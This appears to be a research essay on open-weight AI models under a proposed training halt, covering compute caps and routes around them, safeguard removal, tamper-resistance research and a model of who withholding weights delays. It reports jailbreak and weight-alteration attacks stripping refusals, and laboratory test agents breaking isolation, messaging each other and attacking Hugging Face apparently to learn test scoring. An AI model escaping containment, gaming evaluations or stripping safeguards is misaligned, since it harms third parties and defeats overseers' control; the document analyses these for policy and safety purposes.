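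A limit of about 10²³ operations on further training is far more than a company needs to teach a model its product names or house style, but leading developers use more than that. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3. Scher and colleagues estimate the total training computation at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. The difference suggests that the step from V3 to R1 took several times 10²³ operations, though this is only a rough guide because both estimates are rounded. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips and gave it three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, those three weeks would have exceeded the limit if Mistral used more than about 140 chips.

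A group with 16 H100s could pass 10²³ FLOP without owning a cluster that it had to declare. It would need 73 days at the chips' full rate, or six months at 40%. Scher and colleagues calculate how long such a group would take to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and call the two years for 10²⁴ "somewhat impractical", but six months is practical. The chip rule therefore gives the least protection to the 10²³ limit, which matters most for public models.

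For the largest models, memory would limit such a group before time did. Ordinary training methods need around 16 bytes for every weight, active or not. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights in all, so training it this way would take more than ten terabytes, about eight times what 16 H100s have. The group could instead train a small add-on without changing the original weights, or choose a smaller model. A model with 10 billion weights needs only 160 gigabytes, and 10²³ FLOP would be enough to train it on 1.7 trillion tokens. The run would be illegal once it passed 10²² FLOP without approval, and under the draft, anyone who broke the training limits would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. But with no inspector watching the chips, governments would have to learn of the run from a whistleblower or their intelligence services.

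Open publication also allows a slower way around the cap that may be legal. The draft's limits apply to each training run, and the articles that define and impose them do not add up runs by different people. One group could train and publish a model using just under 10²² FLOP, and a second group could continue training it. Ten such runs would total almost 10²³ FLOP without anyone needing approval. Each handover would take time, and later training might undo some of the earlier learning. The draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds, which could cover a coordinated chain. That restriction would be harder to apply to strangers who build on each other's published models, as people on Hugging Face already do. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model would know its total training compute, and an inspector could ask for that figure.

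Some capability gains need no training. Scher and colleagues mention that someone might discover a way of prompting an old model that makes it much better at some critical task. The provider of a hosted model could block the technique, but people with their own copy of the weights could keep using it without breaching any cap on training.

### Why the cap extends to research papers

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here, mainly because of an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third every year. On that trend, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a hundredth as much after

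log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Anyone with 16 H100s could then produce it in a week, without approval. The difficulty starts sooner, because after two years the 16 chips could produce the same result in less than 12 weeks.

Slower progress would delay this but would hardly prevent it in a halt that might last decades. If the requirement only halved each year, the hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is close to two years of ordinary progress.

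The coalition could lower its thresholds each year instead of restricting research. To keep the same level of control, it would have to lower the chip limit too, from 16 H100s to about five after a year and about two the year after that. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. A research ban is intrusive, but it would affect thousands or tens of thousands of specialists instead of everyone with a powerful computer.

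The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring, but nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

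A closed laboratory would have to give up the same experiments, but an open-weight developer would also have to change what it publishes. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team have released technical papers along with their weights. The draft is meant to stop the circulation of papers that explain, for example, how to train an equally good model with half the operations. Publishing the weights also discloses some research, because people need to know how a model's layers fit together to run it. If the technical body prohibited a new design, a developer could not publish the weights of a model that used it without also disclosing the design.

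Governments would also find it easier to identify the people behind open models. To estimate how many researchers governments would need to track, Scher and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers and announcements from six developers, and found 2,708. About 1,100 of them had worked on the open-weight models Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI had not disclosed enough for a count. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that officials could interview such researchers and monitor where they work.

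In the United States, a publisher could challenge the ban in court. The closest precedent that Scher and colleagues offer is a US rule that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing machine-learning research would raise the same question about a much larger field, where much is already public.

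### What four organisations could still do

A large open-weight laboratory such as Moonshot or Mistral would lose the most. It could not train another model at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or put months of reinforcement learning into its current flagship. It would have to show the training code for its smaller runs to foreign officials, who in Mistral's case would be American and Chinese. It could still sell access to existing models and publish their weights. Its chips would be monitored but could still serve customers. A closed laboratory would face the same freeze on training, so the draft singles out open-weight developers only through its limits on what they may publish.

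A training cap might barely affect a small company that fine-tunes open-weight models for clients. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens of a client's documents takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/450 of the amount that requires approval. Sixteen H100s could do it in about an hour. If the company owned a bigger cluster, it would have to keep the chips in a declared facility and use them remotely, as companies that rent cloud computing already do.

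The Sanders-Casar pause and MIRI's draft would have nearly opposite effects. The Sanders-Casar pause would permit another DeepSeek-V3, since 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations is below its threshold, but it would ban the small company from fine-tuning any model above that threshold. MIRI's draft would prohibit the new model and allow the fine-tuning. For weights that are already public, it seems better to count only the operations added by further training. That count is at least roughly related to how much new ability the training can produce, and using it would not make offenders of hospitals and small firms. But some harmful changes, such as removing a model's refusals, take so little computing that no practical threshold would catch them.

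A university could run and study existing models and train small ones without asking for approval. A model with 7 billion weights could learn from about 240 billion tokens before its training reached 10²² operations. But many computer science departments have more than 16 GPUs and would have to move them or accept inspectors. The research rules would affect a machine-learning group more than the chip limit would. Its members could build a better system for reading X-rays, but they might not be allowed to publish a better general training method or teach it to their students. The approval process would burden a public consortium like the Swiss one less than a company with trade secrets, because inspectors would ask for code and data that the consortium intends to publish anyway.

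A hosting firm would lose the least of the four, because it trains no models and the draft expressly allows chips to run existing ones. It would have to accept continuous checks on its data centres, and the technical body could order it to switch off its chips if inspectors could not tell whether the chips were running models or training them. One proposed solution is to connect the chips with slower cables, since training needs much more traffic between chips than running a model does. Slower cables might delay answers from the largest models, however. Kimi K3.1 Pro at two bytes per weight would fill the memory of 70 H100s, which would have to exchange data quickly to answer promptly. A firm that also offered fine-tuning would need to separate that work from the rest.

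### Does a halt require a ban on open weights?

danielms (2026), an employee of a hosting company, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that stopping frontier development "does not require banning open weight models". danielms sees the greatest danger in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep building more capable successors, and considers stopping frontier development the necessary remedy. The two main reasons for not banning open-weight models, in danielms's view, are that current ones are not capable enough to improve themselves in this way, and that laboratories behind the frontier could not use them to do it because training and research take too much computing power.

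danielms discloses the job at the top of the article. It gives the author a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a hosting firm would keep its business under a cap on training but lose much of it under a ban on open weights. The MIRI draft comes from people with no such interest, and its training rules support the basic claim. They would stop larger runs and limit the further training of public models without prohibiting the release of weights.

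thezvi raises a possible difficulty in discussing the FRONTIER Act. No law, on this view, can let anyone create and publish whatever open model they like, regardless of what the government decides, and also deal with catastrophic risks. That is a strong objection to a law with an exemption for open models. A training cap avoids it, because it restricts the creation of new models and applies the same limit whether or not a developer plans to publish.

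The point about computing holds for most people who download weights. Someone with 16 H100s would need two years at the full rate for a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and research on new models takes many runs, some of which fail. But a laboratory can be behind the frontier and still have plenty of chips. At the rate used above, Mistral's 3,800 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days and 10²⁵ in eleven weeks. If only the leading companies stopped, a laboratory of this size could continue, with its own open-weight model to help. The argument therefore depends on a fixed numerical cap that applies to everyone. The Sanders-Casar Act, which danielms points to as a way of forcing companies to stop, includes such a cap.

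It is less clear how much computing power researchers need to find more efficient training methods. If they can test new methods only on large runs, monitoring chips would slow them down, and the yearly threefold improvement might not continue under a cap. danielms's argument would then hold for longer, and there would be less need for MIRI's research ban. If small experiments are enough, people with public weights and a few chips could make progress without being monitored. The threefold trend cannot show which is the case, because it comes from years when developers' computing power was growing.

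The claim about capability could go out of date sooner, because it concerns "current" models. danielms believes that the models inside frontier companies are far ahead of open-weight models at AI research and that the gap is probably widening. Estimates of the gap in other abilities are smaller. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in July 2026, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives about six months for models in general and describes the gap as stable for several years. These figures do not measure the ability to do AI research, so danielms could be right about that. But if the lag in AI research is also only months, and frontier development continues, open-weight models could reach the dangerous level soon after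 hosted models do.

Three of the MIRI authors reached a different conclusion in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). They compared five plans for stopping or restricting dangerous AI and judged that restricting open release was essential to most of them. Once dangerous weights are public, they argue, controlling the models could become impossible. In one plan, world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and caused substantial harm. Governments would then have to control the running of models as well as their training. They hope to exempt home computers from these controls, unless people already have sufficiently advanced models on them.

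The disagreement is largely about timing. If governments cap training before anyone has built a model that is dangerous simply to run, the public models are tolerable and a ban on releasing them adds little. If they wait until such a model exists, the cap comes too late and they have to keep the model's weights from spreading. Scher and colleagues see no reliable way to predict when a model will become that dangerous. They wrote in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Less than a year later, by Amodei's account, models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. This makes the earlier judgement a weaker basis for a treaty signed now, though it does not show that models have become dangerous simply to run.

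There is also a political reason to leave open weights out of a halt. Astral Codex Ten doubts that open weights can last in the long term but would rather let this become clear with time than use political capital on a ban. Dozens of companies would oppose a ban, as the industry letter of 2026 showed, and some of them might otherwise accept a cap on training.

The case for leaving open weights out of a halt is weakest for models that frontier companies have finished but not released when the halt begins. If danielms is right that these are far ahead of anything public, publishing the weights of one would give everyone a model that the cap was supposed to keep out of reach. Neither the demand to stop frontier development nor the training article in MIRI's draft would prevent this. A narrow rule could cover those models without banning open weights in general.

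## What control over safety is lost and gained when weights are published?

A rule against publishing finished frontier models makes sense only if people are safer while a model stays on its provider's servers. There, the provider can screen requests, identify users, close accounts, correct faults and withdraw the model. Most of these controls don't work on downloaded copies. But publication lets outsiders test, study and use a model without asking permission.

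### Which controls survive publication?

Anthropic runs automated systems that check requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. A downloaded model has no such filter unless the person running it installs one. An organisation that runs a model itself also takes over the logging, monitoring and access rules, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. Criminals have no reason to set up these controls, though a bank will probably manage them well.

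OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai briefly did something similar with GLM-5.3. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and published the weights two weeks later than planned. After that, anyone it had turned away could download the model.

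A provider that knows its users can investigate them and close their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The company passed on intelligence to authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Krikorian objects that revoking access affects only a laboratory's own customers, and that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". The first claim is sound, because someone who loses an account can move to another model, but Anthropic's cases contradict the second, since they involve people who tried to use Claude for malicious purposes. The cases don't show what share of attackers Anthropic catches, because it can't count the misuse it failed to notice.

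Developers keep some ability to correct faults after publishing a model's weights, because hosting companies and careful users will probably install a corrected version. The refusals trained into the model also remain partly effective. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove them but notes that they may still deter casual misuse.

These controls matter more in combination, because none of them works perfectly alone. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected that someone would eventually find a general way round the model's refusals. It therefore kept customer data for 30 days to detect successful attacks and shut them down, which reduced customers' privacy. A developer that publishes its weights can't detect and stop attacks this way, so it has to rely on what it did before release: choosing the training data, testing the model and deciding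 whether to publish it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Withdrawal is the control most completely lost when weights are published. The US government used it on hosted models on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The letter came from the Commerce Department and was signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent it. The order did not cover American customers, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

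According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it argued that other public models could find them without a bypass. This account comes from Anthropic, which was contesting an order against its own product.

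According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. The shutdown took hours to carry out and affected a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use.

The case shows how much a recall's value depends on the government's judgement. If the technique was as limited as Anthropic said, the shutdown prevented little harm. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

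### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer that can't withdraw a model has to estimate before release what other people might turn it into. OpenAI tried this with the larger of its two gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who had expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. The team first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It then refused almost none and kept its general abilities.

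Next they tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate errors. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions. They then compared the results with those of OpenAI's hosted o3 model and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

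In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On outside tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. In hacking, the extra training made no clear difference. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which more training in hacking did not fix.

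The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI had about the release. The first was whether attackers could use extra training to raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High even after extra training. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

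OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that it treated as having High capability in biology. It could rely on safeguards around that product, whereas gpt-oss had to be acceptable without any. This stricter standard is sensible because nobody can recall published weights.

Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated what gpt-oss added to the capabilities already available, because they did not give the rival open-weight models the same dangerous training. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise it for deciding without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without publishing comparable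 tests.

### GLM-5.3 and cyberattack

OpenAI's reassuring result depended on gpt-oss being poor at long, complicated tasks. A year later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which was much better at them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model on isolated systems, carried out for Anthropic. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives many of the figures from those tests. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) describes separate tests by the security firm Irregular.

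| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine (Fasano and colleagues) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking control of a running program (Fasano and colleagues) | 4 of 100 tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| Simulated attacks in several stages (Irregular) | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

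On the first test, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. About five months after the company announced it, anyone could download a model that scored similarly on this test. In another experiment, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's time and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40.

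GLM-5.3 refused a directly malicious request, but one simple technique got it to cooperate 64% of the time and another 92%. A copy whose weights researchers had altered cooperated every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the alteration cut refusals from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other developers published their own altered versions within days of the model's launch.

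The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, but only part of that difference comes from openness. The first two techniques do not require access to the weights, so Z.ai could have made them harder by training stronger refusals, and it could screen requests to its own hosted version. Stronger refusals would do much less against people who alter the weights, which is possible only because Z.ai published them.

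Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so its findings need outside support. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provides some for the capability results. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by mid-September and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. Irregular also found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given.

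There is much less evidence of actual harm, because all of these tests were simulations or controlled experiments. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream found hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent includes both a model and the software around it, so the attackers may not have used open weights. Even if they did, they might have been able to carry out the attack without them.

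### Can safeguards survive modification?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many people who download a model have neither the skill nor the motive to remove its safeguards. This offers less protection once someone else has removed them and shared the altered model. Özcan and colleagues count thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing safeguards has become much easier and more popular in recent months.

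Researchers are therefore looking for safeguards that are harder to remove than a trained refusal. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. They can try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. They can also train the weights to resist an attacker's later changes, which are meant to restore harmful behaviour.

OpenAI tried a mild version of the first approach with gpt-oss by roughly halving the biology in several training datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the reduction, so the reduction seems to have had little effect. Removing nearly all the biology data might work better, but it could also make the model less useful to biologists.

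Results for resistant weights are also discouraging. One well-known method, TAR, adds defensive layers to a model. Özcan and colleagues considered such approaches promising but at an early stage. Researchers had already defeated TAR and a second method, SEAM, with small variations on ordinary fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) showed that attackers could also get past both without any fine-tuning. The designers had assumed that an attacker would need to teach the model something harmful, but the model may already know it. An extra layer of defence reduced the problem but did not solve it.

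Researchers have found it hard to compare such methods because each team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models. Most of frontier developers' technical reports on open-weight models include no results for deliberately modified versions, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The same survey reports that some models resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that an attacker may be able to run that many in minutes for tens of dollars.

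A safeguard that can be removed is still useful if removing it is expensive. Few criminals would pay several million dollars to do so, but a cost of tens of dollars will stop only people who aren't trying very hard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the available safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user could make. It recommends testing what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. For now, a developer should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and publish only if the model would be acceptable without them.

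### What outsiders can do with the weights

Outside testing is the best-documented safety benefit of publication. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government published a detailed evaluation 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and rated GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, altered the weights of GLM-5.3, measured the effect and published embarrassing results in its report on the model, without needing Z.ai's consent.

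Outsiders test hosted models too, but only on terms the provider accepts. Anthropic's staff, US and British government bodies and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. When CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with hosted American models, it tested the American ones with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could provide similar access without the weights being published. They would be more independent if the laboratories could not choose or dismiss them.

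Finding a fault in a model does not fix the copies people already have. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) doubted that open weights would deliver the accountability their supporters promised. The GLM-5.3 tests partly support that doubt, because the public learned how weak the safeguards were after the weights were published.

Published weights also let researchers outside the large laboratories study how models work internally. Research on durable safeguards depends on this access, because testing how well a model resists alteration requires trying to alter it. So far, this research has been better at revealing weaknesses than at repairing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may also use open-weight models to look for flaws in similar hosted models, where monitoring would make a direct search harder.

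The clearest example of defensive use comes from Hugging Face. According to Newsroom America, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions about the incident triggered hosted models' security filters, which are meant to stop attackers. This is only one case, but it is evidence that open models can help defenders when hosted models fail to.

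Security companies have also found open models useful for routine work. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models on tests of investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. An organisation can run such a model on code or logs that it can't send to an outside company. But the largest defensive result so far came from a restricted model, Mythos Preview, which selected defenders used through Anthropic's Project Glasswing to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The balance between defenders and attackers depends on who can get a comparable model elsewhere.

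People who hold their own copy of a model also can't lose it because a company or government withdraws access. The law firm Steptoe drew a similar lesson from the Fable 5 suspension and advised against letting critical work depend on a single tool. The disruption was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed online and customers could switch, but a business that had built a product around Fable 5 would still have had trouble for 19 days.

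### When a laboratory's own agents break out

A provider's controls over customers do not protect anyone from the provider's own use of its models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

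Anthropic had similar failures. According to the news agency Anadolu, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. OpenAI partially suspended training in September after another such incident.

These incidents are strong evidence against trusting a laboratory simply because it keeps its weights private, but they do not show that publishing the weights would have helped. The agents were running on the laboratories' own systems, and staff had not isolated or supervised them properly. If OpenAI had published the same model, it could still have made the same mistake, and other people could have run similar tests with less protection. Open weights did help Hugging Face investigate the break-in afterwards.

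Centralised control let OpenAI stop agents on machines it controlled once it knew what was happening. If a private user's agents broke out, investigators would first have to find the user. The Straits Times reports no evidence that agents based on Chinese models had independently escaped their operators' control, but it mentions at least 20 studies and evaluations that recorded deception, hidden failures or attempts to get round restrictions. The absence of known escapes is only mildly reassuring, because someone running a downloaded model at home may not notice an escape and has little reason to report it.

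A pause on new training would not by itself prevent another such breach, because laboratories could still test the models they had already built. A law would also need rules for internal use, such as outside checks on how staff isolate agents.

### How a pause changes the marginal-risk test

To apply the marginal-risk test, a reviewer should compare the most dangerous version of the new model that an attacker could plausibly produce with what that attacker can already get. Existing models should also be judged by their most dangerous plausible versions, and OpenAI's comparison was weak on this point.

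Anthropic used this reasoning to defend Fable 5. It said that the abilities shown in the government's demonstration were widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5, so taking Fable 5 offline would not keep those abilities from anyone.

How much the release of GLM-5.3 added depends on which people the reviewer has in mind. It added nothing new compared with the best American models, but Kumari notes that those included systems open only to vetted users. Mythos Preview was not a substitute for people without that access, so the fair comparison for them is with older open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which had failed every task on the test of taking control of programs. GLM-5.3 made a real difference to these people, though the next equally capable open model will add much less.

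If reviewers consider only marginal risk, small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a reviewer approves any release that raises the best public score on a hacking test by less than five points. Ten developers publish in turn, each raising the best score by four points. Every release passes, but together they raise the best public score by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering absolute risk as well, which in practice means setting a level of danger that no published model may exceed.

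AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for allowing powerful open models by default, and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which works well when a company can recall its product. The best evidence of harm from published weights may arrive only after release, when they can't be recalled, so it seems reasonable to ask developers of the most capable models for test results before release.

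A long pause would change the comparison. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight lag in hacking at four to seven months. With a lag of that length, a company that publishes its weights mostly gives people similar abilities a little sooner.

Now suppose that a five-year halt begins just after a laboratory finishes a new model, and that everyone obeys it, so no rival can train an equivalent. If the laboratory publishes the weights in the first month, it may bring public access to the model's abilities forward by nearly 60 months instead of about five, even though the model and its test scores are the same as before. A reviewer who kept using the old comparison would approve releases that the halt had made much riskier.

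Delay could also make some releases safer. During the pause, defenders with restricted access to a model could find and fix the software flaws it can exploit. Publishing it in the fourth year might then do far less damage than publishing it in the first. Delay would help less with biological weapons, because defences against them can't be updated as quickly as software.

All of this depends on how effective the halt is. People could still gain similar abilities through theft or by further training existing public models, so a reviewer would need to repeat the comparison during the halt, using what people could do by then.

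## Whom does withholding weights delay?

Withholding a model's weights keeps them from attackers, but also from people who would use the model for defence. It gives defenders a head start only if attackers take longer than defenders to find a substitute, meaning another route to the same capability. In 2026 Commey built a mathematical model to compare how long each group takes.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, studied an older form of this question, whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They discuss an argument by the legal scholar Swire that publishing software code favours defenders, because flaws are hard to hide and programmers fix the ones they learn about. This argument holds only if defenders act quickly enough, and Commey's model includes their speed as a number.

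### Four policies and three groups

The laboratory in the model has already trained a system useful for both attack and defence. It can choose controlled access, keeping the system on its own servers or restricting access in some other way. It can open a defender-first window, giving selected defenders the system at once and publishing the weights later. Or it can publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards such as trained refusals or with minimal restrictions.

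Withholding a model's weights affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute. Opportunistic misusers mostly lack the means to do that and act only when a capable model is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many people and organisations that protect software, including small utilities and volunteers who maintain open-source code.

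Commey gives sophisticated adversaries a substitution rate λ_S and defenders a rate λ_D. Each rate is a constant chance per unit of time of obtaining an adequate substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its rate is the sum of the rates for each route. In the baseline, λ_S is 0.95 and λ_D is 0.70, so adversaries wait just over a year on average and defenders about 17 months.

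A substitute has to work for the task. For example, hosted models were no substitute when Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, because they refused requests containing real attack commands.

All the baseline values are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes. The formulas show which facts matter and in which direction, but they aren't enough to decide whether to release a particular model.

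### Who waits longer under restriction?

To compare access over many years, Commey gives later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. A group's expected access under restriction, in discounted years, is

A = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This is 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09 for adversaries and 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90 for defenders. Restriction therefore gives adversaries about 0.18 discounted years more access than defenders, equivalent to between nine and ten weeks of access today. Commey calls this access inversion. It occurs whenever λ_S is larger than λ_D, because the people the laboratory most wants to delay are then the quickest to get round the restriction.

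A second formula gives what immediate release would add to each group's expected capability by a chosen date:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, t is the time in years, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by then. Commey sets q at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. At one year, release gives adversaries a gain of 1.10 × e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.43 and defenders a gain of 0.95 × e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.47. Defenders gain slightly more, although the model is less useful to them, because they would be more likely to still have no substitute.

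Whether adversaries or defenders gain more from release depends on the date. At three months the same formula gives 0.87 for adversaries and 0.80 for defenders, and the two values are equal at about seven months. A reviewer worried about a wave of attacks just after release could therefore oppose it, while one looking several years ahead could support it, even if they agree on all the rates. Opportunistic misusers have a rate near zero, so release gives them almost the whole capability at any date.

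Commey writes that neither access inversion nor the added capability "makes openness optimal by itself." Both effects concern who has the model and when, but the harm also depends on what each group does with it, how many opportunists join in, and how much damage would be permanent.

### When release overtakes control

In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds the adversary rate at which release and control are equally good:

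λ_S* = ρ × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

θ is the yearly advantage control would have over release if adversaries could never get a substitute, divided by the yearly harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with the model. Release is better when adversaries find substitutes faster than the threshold rate, because control then prevents less of that harm. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, which means an average wait of almost three years for a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year, an average wait of less than nine months.

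The threshold exists only when θ lies between zero and one. θ is below one only if the gains to defenders and ordinary users from release outweigh opportunistic misuse and permanent losses. If they don't, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. When attackers can do far more damage with a model than defenders can undo, θ moves closer to one and the threshold rises. This may be the case in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage there.

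Commey gives no baseline values in this version for how capability turns into harm or protection, so this version has no baseline threshold. But at λ_S = 0.95, adversaries would have the capability for about 73% of discounted time even under control, so release would be better if θ were below 0.73.

### Can selected defenders act first?

A defender-first window protects people only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

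μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

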